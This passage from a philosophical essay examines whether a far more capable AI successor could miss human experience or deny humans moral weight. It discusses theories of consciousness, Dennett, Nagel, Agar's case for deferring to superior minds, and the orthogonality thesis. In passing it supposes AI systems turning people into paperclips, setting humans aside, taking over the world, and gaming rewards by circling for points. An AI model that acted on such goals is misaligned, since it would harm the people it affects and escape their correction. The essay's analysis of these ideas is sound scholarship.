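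A system with more memory and computation might even have a less unified consciousness. Birds have no equivalent of the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of a human brain. Researchers have trained pigeons to respond to something seen with one eye and then tested them with the other. The birds could transfer what they learned through the lower front part of the visual field, but hardly ever what they learned through the upper and outer part. Birch and colleagues leave open whether every bird might be two closely cooperating conscious subjects. A successor that ran on thousands of machines in different cities would raise the same doubt on a larger scale, and it could be less unified than an ordinary person.

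Some overall rankings are possible even though consciousness has several dimensions. Birch and colleagues allow that if one species does better than another on every component of visual richness, its visual experience is richer overall. A successor that surpassed humans on all five dimensions could fairly say that its experience was richer than theirs. But it would be comparing two conscious beings, and its existence would not change the humans' profile.

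### What the main theories imply about larger minds

Mudrik et al. (2025) review five families of scientific theory about consciousness. Nobody has yet shown which of them, if any, is right. In an earlier review, Anil Seth and Tim Bayne (2022) wrote that it was unclear how the leading theories relate to one another, or whether evidence could distinguish them. A successor might know the answer, but until humans do, they can only ask what would follow from each theory.

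According to *global workspace theory*, a piece of information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialized systems at once, for use in reasoning and decisions. Other processing is unconscious. Most of a mind's memory is also unconscious at any moment, so enlarging it doesn't by itself let the mind be conscious of more at once. Someone who learns ten thousand words of Japanese doesn't become more conscious of the sea when she looks at it. But a successor could also have a larger workspace, and attend to hundreds of things at once where humans manage a handful.

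Humans would still qualify as conscious. When a cook burns his hand, information about the burn reaches the systems in his brain that control speech, memory and planning, regardless of how large anyone else's workspace is. A very powerful mind might even have less use for a workspace. Human brains make information compete for a small shared space, and a machine with enough hardware to handle each task separately might not need to.

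Higher-order theories fit Minsky and McCarthy's view better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* explains that on these theories a mental state is conscious because the mind represents that state, for example by having a thought about it. More storage would let a mind represent more of its own states. A successor might therefore be conscious of the steps it takes to recognize a face, which are unconscious in humans.

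The successor would then have more conscious states than a human, but the human's pain would still be conscious, because that takes only a representation of the pain. The successor might manage fifty levels of reflection where a human manages only a few, such as noticing that he is annoyed at being jealous, but higher-order theories require only one. In *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness*, Brown, Lau and LeDoux object that critics have treated the theory as too intellectual, and they list among the misunderstandings the assumption that consciousness is the same thing as metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. If they are right, better introspection might not bring any more experience.

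Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, looks like the theory most likely to support the idea that the successor would be more conscious than humans, because it measures consciousness with a number, Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ is high when a system's parts affect one another so thoroughly that cutting the system in two would destroy much of what it does as a whole. Φ has no known upper limit, so a mind could in principle have a million times as much as a human.

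Φ, however, measures how much information a system integrates, not how much memory or computing power it has. Tononi's example is the sensor in a digital camera. It may have a million light detectors and record a million bits, but each detector works alone, so the sensor as a whole integrates nothing. Adding another billion detectors would not change that. The theory's supporters also hold that Φ depends on a machine's physical wiring and not on its software, and that ordinary computers have very little of it whatever program they run. By their account, a successor running on such a computer could be more intelligent than any human and still be less conscious than a mouse.

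The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a system can also have a high Φ with little capability. A large enough grid of simple logic gates, connected in the right way, would have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing that anyone would call thinking. Aaronson took this as a refutation of the theory, while Tononi accepted that the grid would be conscious. Either way, a more capable system can have a lower Φ than a less capable one.

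Integrated information theory describes one way for a larger mind to end human experience. In the theory's standard form, when two systems overlap, only the one with more integrated information (higher Φ) is conscious. If a successor joined human brains so tightly that the whole network integrated more information than any single brain, the people in it would stop having experiences of their own. A successor that remained separate from human brains would not have this effect.

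Capability matters even less in some theories. According to *recurrent processing theory*, another of the five reviewed by Mudrik et al., conscious perception arises when later stages of sensory processing send signals back to earlier ones. This feedback requires neither a large memory nor clever reasoning, and it probably occurs in many animals.

Ned Block's thought experiment, which Elamrani retells, casts doubt on any theory that identifies experience with a pattern of computation. In it, a hundred billion people each act as one neuron and signal to one another by radio, together reproducing the organization of a human brain. Block finds it implausible that the system would have experiences. Many philosophers disagree, because neurons seem no more likely than people to form a mind. But if Block is right, a successor could add computation indefinitely without adding any experience.

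*Illusionism* leads most directly to the denial claim. Illusionists think that experience seems to have private, indescribable qualities because the brain misrepresents its own workings. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory helps explain how this could happen. In Elamrani's account, the theory holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention. A successor with exact records of its own workings might not need such a crude model. If a human said that no words could capture an ache, the successor might take the statement as only the output of an inaccurate model.

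If illusionism is true, the successor would be right that humans lack these special qualities, but it would lack them too. Illusionists don't usually conclude that nobody is conscious. Daniel Dennett, the most prominent of them, begins *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds* (1997) by saying that the best reason to think robots might one day be conscious is that humans are conscious and are a sort of robot themselves. Pain still exists on his view, as a complicated state that seizes attention, ruins concentration and makes people beg for relief. If such a state can't matter morally because it lacks the special qualities, then nothing that happens to the successor matters morally either.

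### Evidence from amnesia and from other animals

If consciousness depends on records of the last two or three minutes, as Minsky suggested, people who cannot keep such records should be barely conscious. A brain infection left the British musician Clive Wearing with a memory that lasted less than a minute. He kept a diary, as McCarthy's robot would, and repeatedly wrote in it that he was now awake for the first time, crossing out earlier entries because he didn't remember writing them. His condition distressed him greatly, and he compared it to being dead. His diary and his distress make it hard to believe that he felt nothing.

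In 2010, Justin Feinstein, Melissa Duff and Daniel Tranel showed sad and happy films to five patients with severe amnesia to test the connection between memory and emotion. Within minutes the patients had forgotten most of what they had seen, but they went on feeling happy or sad, and their sadness did not depend on remembering what had caused it.

These patients could still hold information in mind for several seconds, so the evidence doesn't rule out that experience needs very brief memory. But it does weaken any argument a successor might make for dismissing human pain because humans forget so much. An ordinary person remembers far more than Wearing does, but that is no reason to think a broken finger hurts Wearing less.

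Processing can also happen without experience. People with *blindsight*, which results from damage to the brain's main visual area, report that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can use information about objects there to guide their actions. On the standard interpretation, which Birch and colleagues describe, they have no conscious experience of those objects. A successor that processed a million times as much information as a human could likewise do most of that processing without experience.

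Experiments on other animals provide some evidence about feeling in particular. In one, rats had to enter a cold chamber to reach a sugar solution. They put up with lower temperatures when the solution was sweeter, which suggests that they weigh pleasant and unpleasant things against each other in a common currency. Iguanas and hermit crabs gave similar results, and a hermit crab has a tiny nervous system compared with a rat's. Birch and colleagues warn that combining information from different senses may not require consciousness, and that nobody has compared how sophisticated these trade-offs are across species. The experiments make it less likely that only large brains can find things good or bad, but they don't measure how strongly a crab feels the cold.

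Some people have proposed counting neurons as a rough guide to how much an animal can feel. The human brain has about 86 billion and an African elephant's has about 257 billion, so on this measure an elephant would count for three humans. But nearly all of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. Most human neurons are there too, yet the few people born without a cerebellum are plainly conscious, despite having trouble with balance and speech. If only neurons in the cerebral cortex are counted, humans, with about 16 billion, rank well above elephants, with fewer than 6 billion, but below long-finned pilot whales, with about 37 billion by one estimate.

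Adam Shriver reviewed the arguments for this measure in 2022 for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He found no straightforward evidence that differences in neuron counts reliably predict the capacities that matter for welfare, and he argued that many explanations of how more neurons would produce stronger feelings fit poorly with what scientists know about brains. He advised against relying on neuron counts alone. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's cerebrum to stop severe epilepsy, and people don't assume that the child then feels half as much pain from a grazed knee.

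More intelligent animals might even need less intense pain. The biologist Richard Dawkins has suggested that an intelligent animal could learn from a mild warning what a less intelligent one would learn only from a severe shock. A successor that could predict what would damage it might hardly need pain at all. Dawkins's suggestion is speculative, and evolution could just as well have given every animal pain strong enough to make it stop what it is doing. If he is right, though, the successor's greater intelligence would be a reason to expect that humans feel some injuries more strongly than it does.

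## How a far more capable mind could recognise or miss human experience

In Voltaire's story *Micromégas* (1752), two giants land on Earth and look for inhabitants. Micromégas, from a planet circling Sirius, is 37 kilometres tall, and The Public Domain Review's *Micromégas by Voltaire (1752)* puts his species' lifespan at around 10.5 million years. His companion from Saturn is about two kilometres tall. They walk round the planet in 36 hours, feeling about with their hands, and find nobody. The Saturnian immediately concludes that Earth is uninhabited. Micromégas replies that the Saturnian's small eyes also can't see certain faint stars that do exist.

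With microscopes, the two giants find a whale in the Baltic. Micromégas examines it and sees no reason to think it has a soul, so both are inclined to conclude that Earth has no minds. Then they pick up a ship full of philosophers, and Micromégas notices that the specks are talking to each other. The Saturnian can't hear them and supposes they don't speak, because speech requires thought and he finds it absurd that such creatures could think. Micromégas makes an ear trumpet from a thumbnail clipping, and within a few hours the giants understand French. One of the specks then astonishes the Saturnian by measuring his height with a surveying instrument.

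With better instruments, the giants correct their first mistake, and human speech and geometry convince them that humans are intelligent. But Micromégas badly misjudges what human life is like. He reasons that creatures with so little matter must be almost pure spirit and enjoy pure happiness. The philosophers shake their heads, and one tells him that most people are mad, wicked and miserable.

A successor would hardly overlook humans as the Saturnian did, but it could observe everything they do and still not recognise that they have minds.

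### Predicting people from physics alone

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do. An engineer can use physics to work out what would happen to an alarm clock full of liquid helium. A clock's owner can ignore the physics and expect the alarm at seven because she set it for seven. Someone playing chess against a computer does best to treat it as a rational opponent that wants to win and can see which moves would lose its rook. Dennett calls this third method the *intentional stance*, and he argues that anything whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs and desires.

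Nozick objected to the view that having beliefs depends on whether the intentional stance is useful. Suppose Martians arrive who are so intelligent that humans are to them as simple thermostats are to clever engineers. They can calculate the movements of every particle on Wall Street and know days in advance where the Dow Jones index will close, without ever needing to think of anyone as wanting or believing anything. The view then seems to imply that, from the Martians' point of view, humans have no beliefs.

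Dennett begins his reply with a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and his vocal cords will vibrate. But he could have dialled with his other hand or used different words, or a colleague could have placed the order, and the market would have responded in almost the same way. In each case, somebody decided to buy 500 shares. Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern. Dennett compares them to someone who doesn't realise that various devices can serve as an engine's spark plug, and so doesn't understand the engine.

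Next he imagines a Martian and a human competing to predict what will happen after they hear a Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her side of the conversation reveals that someone she calls "dear" will be home within the hour with his boss, and that she wants him to buy wine. The human predicts that a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after tracking the car through every junction, including one where it has to slow down to avoid a crash. The human knows nothing about the junctions, so her success looks like magic to the Martian.

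A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford objected that the Martian could also have calculated the human's prediction, since the human obeys the laws of physics too. Dennett answered that the Martian would then watch the prediction appear word by word, as if on a Ouija board, and would still be baffled that a piece of machinery with so little information could get it right.

Dennett points out a flaw in his own story. A Martian who competes against a human is treating her as someone who makes predictions and wants to win. He could repair the story by disguising the human as a Martian, but he thinks the flaw is instructive. Beings that observe, theorise and communicate have to see themselves as having beliefs, so they have the concept they would need to understand humans, even if they fail to apply it.

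This is a good answer to the idea that human beliefs would stop being real if a clever enough mind examined them. It gives less assurance that a successor would notice them, since Dennett allows that his Martians might not. The transhumanist philosopher Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, gives a practical reason to expect that it would. He argues that calculating people's behaviour from their atoms would take longer than the age of the universe. Predictions can also defeat themselves, because a woman who is told she will order soup can order salad out of spite. A successor could keep its predictions secret, but it would still need a shortcut for making them, and the best one found so far is to consider what people want and believe.

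### From belief to experience

The intentional stance works, at least a little, on many things. Dennett applies it to clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician told him always wants to find the best way to the ground. Hardly anyone thinks that a thermostat feels the cold. A successor could therefore accept that humans have beliefs and desires, including a desire to avoid pain, and still doubt that there is anything it is like to have them. Dennett's reply to Nozick answers the charge that humans don't think, but the denial claim is about experience.

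He takes up experience in *Sweet Dreams* (2005), again with Martians. These Martians do use the intentional stance and can learn human languages, but they might be *zombies*, the philosophical term for beings that behave intelligently without having any experience. They study soliloquies, novels, thought balloons in cartoons and the work of neuroscientists. They don't appreciate Picasso's paintings, but they notice what people pay for them and how human hormones respond to them. They also discover that many humans believe consciousness is private and inaccessible to outsiders.

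Dennett sees no good reason for the Martians to accept this belief. If their methods must leave something out, he asks, how do humans know it is there? He admits that the Martians would never learn everything about human consciousness, but nobody could learn everything about a grain of sand either, and he thinks what they missed would matter no more than it does for the sand. In *Who's On First?* he calls his method an "explicitly third-person approach to human consciousness", which begins with what people say about their minds and leaves open which of their statements are true.

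Dennett, an illusionist, thinks that pain has no private quality for the Martians to miss. Anyone who believes it has one will think that the Martians could complete his whole research programme without learning that pain feels bad.

Nagel (1974) argues in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* that facts about experience are accessible only from a particular type of viewpoint. A Martian without eyesight could understand a rainbow as a physical phenomenon, but not its place in human experience. Most bats perceive by sonar, and humans can't imagine what that is like. They still believe that it is like something, and that bats feel some kind of pain, fear and hunger. Intelligent bats or Martians would be in the same position when thinking about humans. Nagel says they would be wrong to conclude that being human isn't like anything precise, and that humans know this conclusion is wrong because they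 know what being human is like.

The philosopher Colin McGinn reverses the example with an intelligent bat named Tim Nigel. Nigel's species hears only one pitch, whereas humans hear many and enjoy music. Nigel concludes that he doesn't know what hearing music is like for humans, which is different from concluding that they experience nothing when they hear it.

If Nagel is right, a successor could believe that humans have experience without being able to imagine it. But it could not directly inspect the knowledge humans have of their own pain, so it would need some other reason to believe in that pain. Its reasons would depend on where it came from and whether it had any experience of its own.

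### A successor that remembers being human

A successor that used to be an unaugmented human might remember breaking an arm. If it remembered how the break felt, it would have strong evidence against the claim that unaugmented humans lack morally relevant experience, because it had only a human's memory and speed of thought at the time. It could extend that conclusion to other humans as people do to their neighbours, because their brains and behaviour resemble what its own used to be. When someone told it that a stubbed toe throbbed, it would remember what it had meant when it used the same word.

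A successor's memories of human experience might not last. Adults can't remember being newborns, so they can't use their own past to learn what a newborn feels. After a thousand years, a successor might know that it had once had an arm in plaster but not remember the pain. Or it might remember the pain faintly and wrongly conclude that human pain had always been faint, when only the memory had faded.

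Nagel doubts that a man gradually turning into a bat could imagine beforehand what his later experiences would be like. A successor looking back on its earlier experiences has an easier task if it has kept enough of its old mind. It might even be able to switch off its enhancements temporarily, burn a finger, and remember the pain after switching them back on.

The philosopher Susan Schneider suggests a related experiment in *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), an essay in the magazine Nautilus. Engineers are developing brain chips to treat memory disorders such as Alzheimer's disease. If a chip replaced a region that consciousness depends on, the patient might notice that some experience had gone, which would be evidence that this kind of chip can't support consciousness. Someone who became a successor one chip at a time would have made many such comparisons. However, if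 a chip did exactly what the old neurons did, the patient would insist that nothing had changed, even if some experience had gone.

A similar problem affects a successor that began as a digital copy of a human brain. The copy would have the person's memories even if it had no experience. It could describe her childhood toothache in detail, but the description would be no better evidence than her diary. Remembering human life would give the successor special insight only if it could feel something when it remembered.

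### A conscious successor that was never human

People infer that other people and some animals are conscious because their brains and bodies resemble our own. A conscious machine that had never been human could reason from its own experience, but not from such a similarity. Schneider thinks it might pose a "problem of biological consciousness" and ask whether living tissue can support experience, as people now ask about silicon. She also thinks it could use its own experience as a starting point for recognising experience in humans.

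A successor's best evidence would probably be human reports of experience. People call some pains dull and others sharp. For at least three hundred years they have wondered whether one person's blue might look like another person's yellow. A machine trained on human writing could learn to talk this way without having any experience, but humans had no other species to copy, so the simplest explanation is that they have experiences and are trying to describe them. A successor could still adopt illusionism, but that would apply to its own experience too.

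The successor would learn less from behaviour alone than from comparing cases in which the injury or the information is the same but the report differs. A hand can jerk back from a flame by reflex. Dental anaesthetic, however, relieves pain without repairing the tooth, and patients with blindsight use information about objects that they say they can't see. By finding how the brain differs between such cases, the successor could learn what accompanies reported experience in humans without assuming that humans work as it does.

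A far more capable successor could miss human experience by starting with a theory of consciousness. Suppose every conscious mind it knows is a machine that keeps a complete log of its own states. It might conclude that consciousness requires a complete log, and every case it had examined would fit. Someone who had seen only birds fly might likewise conclude that flight requires feathers. Greater intelligence wouldn't reliably correct this error, because the successor would have no other kind of conscious mind to test the theory on.

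Humans could test the successor's theory of consciousness, unless the successor used the theory to dismiss them. It would infer from their patchy memories that they weren't conscious, and then treat their reports of pain as meaningless for that reason. Nothing humans said could then count against the theory. Human scientists risk the same circular reasoning, because they built their own theories of consciousness mostly on evidence from human brains.

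### A successor with no experience

Schneider gives two reasons to think that the most intelligent machines may have no experience. Companies might avoid building conscious machines because these could lead to accusations of slavery and even a ban on the technology. A self-improving machine might also find consciousness inefficient. In humans, consciousness is associated with new tasks that need slow, focused attention, while an experienced driver can follow a familiar road with little conscious attention. A mind that had mastered everything might never need that kind of attention.

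The efficiency argument is far from conclusive. Even a mind with expert knowledge of everything else would still face new problems, because other successors would be hard to predict. A machine also might not have to solve familiar problems unconsciously just because humans often do.

Dennett and Pearce disagree about what a successor without experience would miss, if one existed. Dennett thinks his zombie Martians, which have no experience, would miss nothing important about human consciousness. Pearce thinks a zombie AI "can't know or care" about the feelings of others. He asks what such an AI would suppose people who spend their lives investigating consciousness were doing.

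The truth may lie between these positions. A woman who has been blind from birth can learn that other people see, that they see badly in the dark, and which of her coats they call red. The successor could likewise learn that humans have states they call experiences, that anaesthetics stop these states, and that people will give up a great deal to avoid some of them. It could predict exactly when a patient would say "that hurts". But the blind woman has some idea what sort of thing seeing is because she can hear and feel, whereas the successor would have no experience of any kind to compare with the patient's.

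A far more capable successor might believe people when they say they have experiences. Or it might explain everything they say by the workings of their brains and conclude that it had no reason to suppose they had experiences as well. A conscious successor could see the flaw in that reasoning, because the same argument would show that its own pain didn't exist, but a successor without experience would have no such counterexample.

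A far more capable successor could also misunderstand the word "experience". It might learn the word from humans, look for something in itself that the word could describe, and settle on its constant, detailed monitoring of its own processes. It would then find that humans do very little of this and sincerely conclude that they experience almost nothing. Its measurements could all be accurate, but it would be wrong about what the word means. More memory and computing power would only make the difference between itself and humans look larger.

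*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) cites work holding that consciousness is essential to *social cognition*, the ability to understand and deal with other minds. If that is right, a successor without experience might be bad at understanding people. But the paper also notes that humans tend to explain inanimate things as if they had minds. Being conscious may therefore make a mind quicker to see experience in others without making its judgments reliable.

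### Slowness and predictability

Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so a chip that switched a billion times a second would be five million times faster:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 200 = 5,000,000

Switching speed is not the same as speed of thought. But if a successor did think five million times faster than a human, a one-second scream would seem to it to last about 58 days, and the man under the beam would look almost motionless.

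People have a similar difficulty with plants, whose movements are mostly too slow to notice, and overcome it by speeding up film. The successor could do the same with a recording of the man, but it would be more likely to misjudge him if it had already decided that nothing so slow was worth recording. How slow he seems also depends on who is watching. A still faster mind could find the successor slow, but that would not make the successor's experiences disappear.

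People's behaviour can be predictable because of what they feel. Anyone can safely predict that a cook who picks up a red-hot pan will shout, because burns hurt. Predictability could also mislead a far more capable mind into missing such feelings, because people tend to think of anything they can predict exactly as a mere mechanism.

Dennett's comparison with the thermostat gives a better measure of how simple something is. A thermostat's control unit could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, because hardly anything inside it is specific to heating a room. Humans are connected to their surroundings in such varied and intricate ways that they would notice almost any such substitution. A successor that classed humans with thermostats because it could predict both would overlook this difference, which doesn't depend on how clever the observer is. But the difference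 concerns what humans can represent, and doesn't by itself show that they feel anything.

### Whether real superintelligence includes understanding others

Pearce (2016), in *Empathetic Super-Intelligence*, argues that any being that fails to understand that others' experiences are as real as its own is fundamentally ignorant, and therefore by definition not superintelligent. His concept of *full-spectrum superintelligence* includes the ability to take other perspectives, to tell the important from the trivial, and to reason about many different kinds of consciousness.

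Pearce's model for perspective-taking is *mirror-touch synaesthesia*, an uncommon condition in which someone who sees another person get hurt may feel a stab of pain too. A full-spectrum superintelligence would have a much more general form of this ability, and Pearce expects it to understand people's thoughts and feelings better than they do.

Pearce is right that missing someone's pain is an intellectual failure as well as a lack of kindness. If humans have experience, a mind that denied it would be mistaken about the world, however much physics it knew. But the argument from the definition of superintelligence only settles which minds to call superintelligent, and a successor that exceeds humans in memory, speed and reasoning might not be one of them. Pearce lists six abilities that make up full-spectrum superintelligence, and he thinks more computer processing power clearly speeds up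 only one, the rule-following intelligence that IQ tests measure. So on his account a successor could be immensely powerful and know nothing about experience, and he regards zombie AI as a real risk.

His view that digital computers have no insight into consciousness is more contentious. It relies partly on the idea that brains create unified experience through quantum effects, which he acknowledges is not a mainstream view.

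A reader named G Gordon Worley III raised a different objection in a comment on *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, a 2019 reprint of part of Pearce's essay. Humans understand other people by reusing the machinery with which they understand themselves, and Worley saw no reason to assume that a superintelligence would do the same. If it used separate machinery, it could model a human's fear without feeling any. Another commenter replied that an intelligence isn't full-spectrum unless it understands every subjective point of view, but conceded that a zombie AI might take over the world without that understanding.

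If the successor built a sufficiently detailed model of a frightened person, the model might itself be frightened. The successor would then contain fear, but the part of it that made decisions might have access only to the model's predictions.

Even a successor that mirrored human feelings could misjudge them. Someone with mirror-touch synaesthesia feels her own version of another person's pain, which is a reasonable guide because human nervous systems are similar. If the successor's pains were very unlike human ones, its version of a toothache might be far too weak, or might not resemble a toothache at all. It would have to ask people whether it had got the feeling right. Voltaire's Micromégas didn't ask humans how they felt, and learned that they were unhappy only because the philosophers corrected him.

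Pearce expects that a mind that felt other people's pain as its own could not hurt them wantonly. But he acknowledges that sociopaths know their victims suffer and don't care. A successor that knew in this way that humans suffer would have no grounds for the denial claim but could still adopt the exclusion claim.

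## Whether greater intelligence brings better moral judgement

A successor that knew humans suffer and still gave their suffering no weight would disagree with almost every human about morality. When people disagree about chess or engineering with someone much cleverer, they usually suspect that they are wrong themselves. Agar thinks they should also doubt their own judgement when they disagree with far superior minds about moral status. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, the psychologists Myers and Everett describe a similar, usually unspoken assumption that better performance will make an AI system more moral.

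### The case for deferring

Agar compares humans to a student who takes a better mathematician's word that 0.99 recurring equals 1. He limits the argument to sincere beings, since a brilliant liar should not be trusted in this way.

Agar draws on the philosopher Michael Smith to explain why morality might resemble mathematics in this respect. For Smith, a true moral claim is one that people would accept if they were ideally rational and informed. Agar expects a successor to reason better than humans and to know every morally relevant fact they know, and more. Nobody will ever be ideally rational and informed, and a successor would still make mistakes, but he concludes that its moral judgements are more likely than human ones to hold up at the end of rational inquiry.

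The mathematics example helps Agar less than it seems to, because a student can check the result. Call the recurring decimal x:

x = 0.999…

10x = 9.999…

10x − x = 9

x = 1

Agar holds that humans cannot properly understand the criteria for a moral status above their own, so they could not check an argument that the successor had such a status. Humans also have no agreed list of solved moral problems to test the successor on. They could ask it about cases where they feel certain, such as slavery, but the expected answers would show only that it agreed with them.

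Being closer to the ideal overall also does not guarantee being closer on a particular question. A tourist with an excellent map may take longer to cross a river than a local who has no map but knows that the bridge is closed. Agar assumes that enhanced beings would know all the morally relevant facts that humans know, but a successor that had never felt pain might lack one of the most important, which is what pain feels like.

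Smith's account also works only if ideal reasoners agree. Suppose two minds with perfect logic and complete information consider the man trapped under the beam, and only one judges that his pain is a reason to stop. A successor would then have no single ideal verdict to approach. Better reasoning would bring it closer to what a perfect version of itself would think, which humans might have no reason to accept.

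### Whether rational minds would agree

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considers what might happen once machines can design machines more intelligent than themselves. David Hume thought that a being could have any values, however intelligent and rational it was. Immanuel Kant thought that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. Chalmers says that if Kant was right and more intelligent beings are also more rational, an explosion of intelligence should bring a "morality explosion".

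There are several ways to resist that conclusion. Greater intelligence might not bring greater rationality. Kant might have meant a kind of rationality that already includes morality, which a brilliant engineer could lack. Intelligence might also affect a mind's values without improving them. Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain. He notes that discussions of AI tend to assume a mind whose goals are separate from its reasoning, but that it isn't obvious that every AI will work this way, or that humans do.

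On Hume's view, facts can change some desires. A reader makes this point in a comment on Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?*, using the example of someone who wants a glass of gin and learns that the glass contains petrol. She no longer wants to drink it, but she still wants gin. Similarly, learning that humans suffer would give a successor a reason to change its behaviour only if it already cared about suffering.

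*Against Coercion* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that if moral values are objective, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will follow them regardless of what its designers want. But it also points out that agents can break moral rules, but not physical laws, and that this is why praise and blame make sense. A successor could therefore discover that human pain matters and still ignore it, unless a genuine moral agent is by definition one that wouldn't.

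Even if rational minds came to agree on values, those values might not favour humans. The Oxford University Press essay starts from the premise that every rational agent wants knowledge, because understanding the world helps it pursue any goal. In seeking that knowledge, superintelligent machines might discover a God or a cosmic purpose and reprogram their own desires to serve it. Humans might be irrelevant to that purpose, so even machines designed to be friendly could conclude that humans don't matter and reluctantly set them aside. The essay calls it "illicitly anthropocentric" to assume that the correct values would be kind to us.

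On Smith's account, if all ideal reasoners agreed that human experience had no moral weight, the exclusion claim would be true. Humans could reasonably demand a great deal of evidence before believing that ideal reasoners would agree on this. One successor's opinion would be weak evidence. The same opinion from many successors, some built by rival companies and some descended from humans, would be stronger evidence, provided they had not copied it from one another.

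One of Van Belle's eight principles is that advanced minds might differ morally far more than humans do, so that the best would be better than any human and the worst more malicious than humans can imagine. He has high confidence in this and in the idea that more sentient beings would draw finer moral distinctions, for example by judging individual humans separately from humanity. He has low confidence that they would be morally better, partly because power corrupts. If he is right about how much they would differ, humans would have to rely on their own judgement alone to choose which successor to defer to.

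### Understanding morality without caring about it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave Hume's view its best-known modern form, the *orthogonality thesis*. Under this thesis, a mind could combine nearly any level of intelligence with nearly any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence wants as many paperclips as possible and turns all matter, including people, into paperclips.

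Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, defends the thesis against two objections. One is that moral reasoning depends on the same abilities as other reasoning, so a mind that surpassed humans at everything else should surpass them at ethics too. The philosopher Peter Railton supports this link with evidence about the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. In a summary of his article, Dung also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great twentieth-century scientists supported Nazi Germany. That is weak evidence about intelligence, because many of those scientists were Jewish or had Jewish colleagues, and so had reasons other than intelligence to oppose the Nazis.

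Dung grants that a superintelligence might give the best answers to moral questions, but replies that it might not care about them. A machine that wanted only paperclips could write excellent ethics papers and go on making paperclips. It could reconsider its goal, but it would normally have no motive to change it, since it would make fewer paperclips if it stopped caring about them.

Humans sometimes change their deepest aims after thinking about them. Dung answers that if a human's final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, people don't revise them. He adds that AI systems may differ from humans here. His argument is most convincing for a mind with one simple goal. A successor with many conflicting goals, like a human, would have to decide how to balance them, and moral reflection might affect that decision.

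The other objection, which Dung takes from Olle Häggström, combines three claims: there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence could know them, and *moral internalism* is correct. Internalism in its strong form is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. A superintelligence that knew the moral truths would then want to act on them. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that such truths exist. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45% rejected it or leaned towards rejecting it.

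Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a professor of ethics says that torture is wrong but feels no reluctance to torture people, a strong internalist will say that the professor is using the words without making the judgement. The same would be true of a superintelligence that said "killing is wrong" while turning people into paperclips, so the truth of internalism would not prevent it from killing.

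Most of this is compatible with what Agar says. Dung asks how a superintelligence would behave, whereas Agar asks whether humans should believe its moral judgements, and an agent may know what is right and still act wrongly. But Dung's reply about internalism makes Agar's requirement of sincerity harder to satisfy. If strong internalism is true, a successor with no moral motivation never makes a sincere moral judgement, so its announcement that humans didn't count would not be a moral opinion they could defer to.

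Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, discuss three ways that greater intelligence could lead a mind to behave better. Being kind might benefit the mind itself, a kind disposition might last as the mind grew more powerful, or the mind might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that each of these is either insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent AI unless its designers plan for it.

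Dung finds some support for the idea that goals and intelligence are independent in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for certain results. Engineers can train systems to pursue almost any reward. Some systems that play video games have become skilled at something pointless, moving in circles forever to collect points. Dung leaves open whether training on just any reward could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

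*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that values and knowledge are independent, at least in living things. Values and knowledge evolved together because both serve an organism's survival and growth. However, values that serve survival don't have to include concern for others. For example, some wasps lay their eggs in living caterpillars, which the larvae then eat.

### Whether it knows enough about human lives

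In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed judging which of two pleasures is better in quality by asking people who have experienced both, and accepting the one that all or almost all of them prefer. He thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and wrote that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side of the question.

Mill's standard requires a competent judge to have experienced both of the pleasures being compared. A successor could argue that humans fail this standard because they have never had a successor's pleasures, but a machine that has never lived a human life fails it too. Reasoning faster would not make the machine a competent judge, just as knowing chemistry does not qualify someone who has never tasted a mango to say whether mangoes are nicer than peaches.

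A successor that developed from a human would have lived both kinds of life. If almost every such successor said that it would never go back, this would be good evidence that its new life was better. The evidence would not be conclusive, because a successor can lose the ability to enjoy what it has given up. Mill similarly thought that many people who settle for lower pleasures have lost their capacity for higher ones. A successor that can work out every possible hand at a glance may find card games dull, but it can't infer from this how much humans enjoy them.

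The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* (2022), proposes a "Shakespeare Test" of whether future civilisations could still appreciate Shakespeare's works. He uses it to decide which futures are worth wanting, but it could also serve as a rough check on a successor's competence, because a mind that understood nothing in *Othello* would be a poor judge of what jealousy does to a human life.

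Even a fully competent judge, in Mill's sense, would decide only which life was better to live. Mill didn't think this settled whose happiness counts. He wanted happiness to extend, as far as possible, "to the whole sentient creation", which includes the pig and the fool. The judge's preference might help to support ranking one life above another, but it gives no support to excluding any sentient being from moral concern.

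A successor that recognised the gap in its knowledge might want to keep humans around. Van Belle suggests that advanced minds could protect older species as insurance, because they might be unable to reproduce some human experiences without a biological body. He thinks they might even envy people's ability to fall in love or enjoy a meal. That would be a reason to preserve some humans, but not necessarily to care whether they were happy.

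### A judge with an interest in the outcome

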